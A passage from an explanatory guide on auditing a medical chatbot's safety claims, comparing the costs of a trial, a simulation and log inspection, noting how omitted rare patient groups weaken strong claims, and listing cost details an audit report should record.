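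The trial costs about four times as much as the simulation for the weaker claim and almost 16 times as much for the stronger one. The ratio rises because the two methods have similar fixed costs, which matter less as the number of conversations grows. It approaches the ratio of their costs per conversation, $25 to $1.50, or about 17 to 1.

Part of the gap arises because clinicians read every log but only a sample of the simulated conversations. If they read every simulated conversation too, the simulation would cost $3,325,292 for the stronger claim, slightly more than the inspection. A client comparing the two quotes should first ask whether they are based on the same graders.

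The trial remains the most expensive option no matter who does the grading, because paying $15 to each participant needed for the stronger claim would cost almost $4.5 million.

The totals for the stronger claim are also optimistic because they keep the fixed costs the same. Ten days of staff time may be enough to hand over 2,995 conversations but not 299,572. One clinician would need about 12 years to read them all, so the auditor would have to hire, train and supervise a large team. The simulation would also need far more patient cases.

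Omissions also matter more as the claim becomes stronger. If 1 patient in 10,000 has a rare condition and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations with those patients, that alone makes the claim of 1 in 100,000 false. An auditor could easily leave such patients out of a simulation.

A client can check any of these budgets by changing one assumption at a time. For the inspection of 299,572 logs, cutting the price of a review from $10 to $8 would save about $599,000, while 20 more days of the auditor's time would add $20,000. The client should therefore get a firm price for reviews before negotiating the auditor's daily rate.

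### What an audit report should record about cost

An auditor can record most of this in half a page. Trade secrets are seldom a reason to leave it out. A client who wants to keep the fee private can still publish the number of working days and the amount of computing used.

- The claim, the version of the system, and the number of trials planned and completed
- Working days for the auditor and for the company's staff, listed separately
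- Computing used, its value at ordinary prices, and who paid for it
- Fixed costs and the cost of each additional trial
- Tools from earlier audits, and how the auditor divided their cost
- The fee, who paid it, and any unpaid work or donations
- Delays, and any harm to participants or outsiders
- Checks that the auditor dropped for lack of time, money or access
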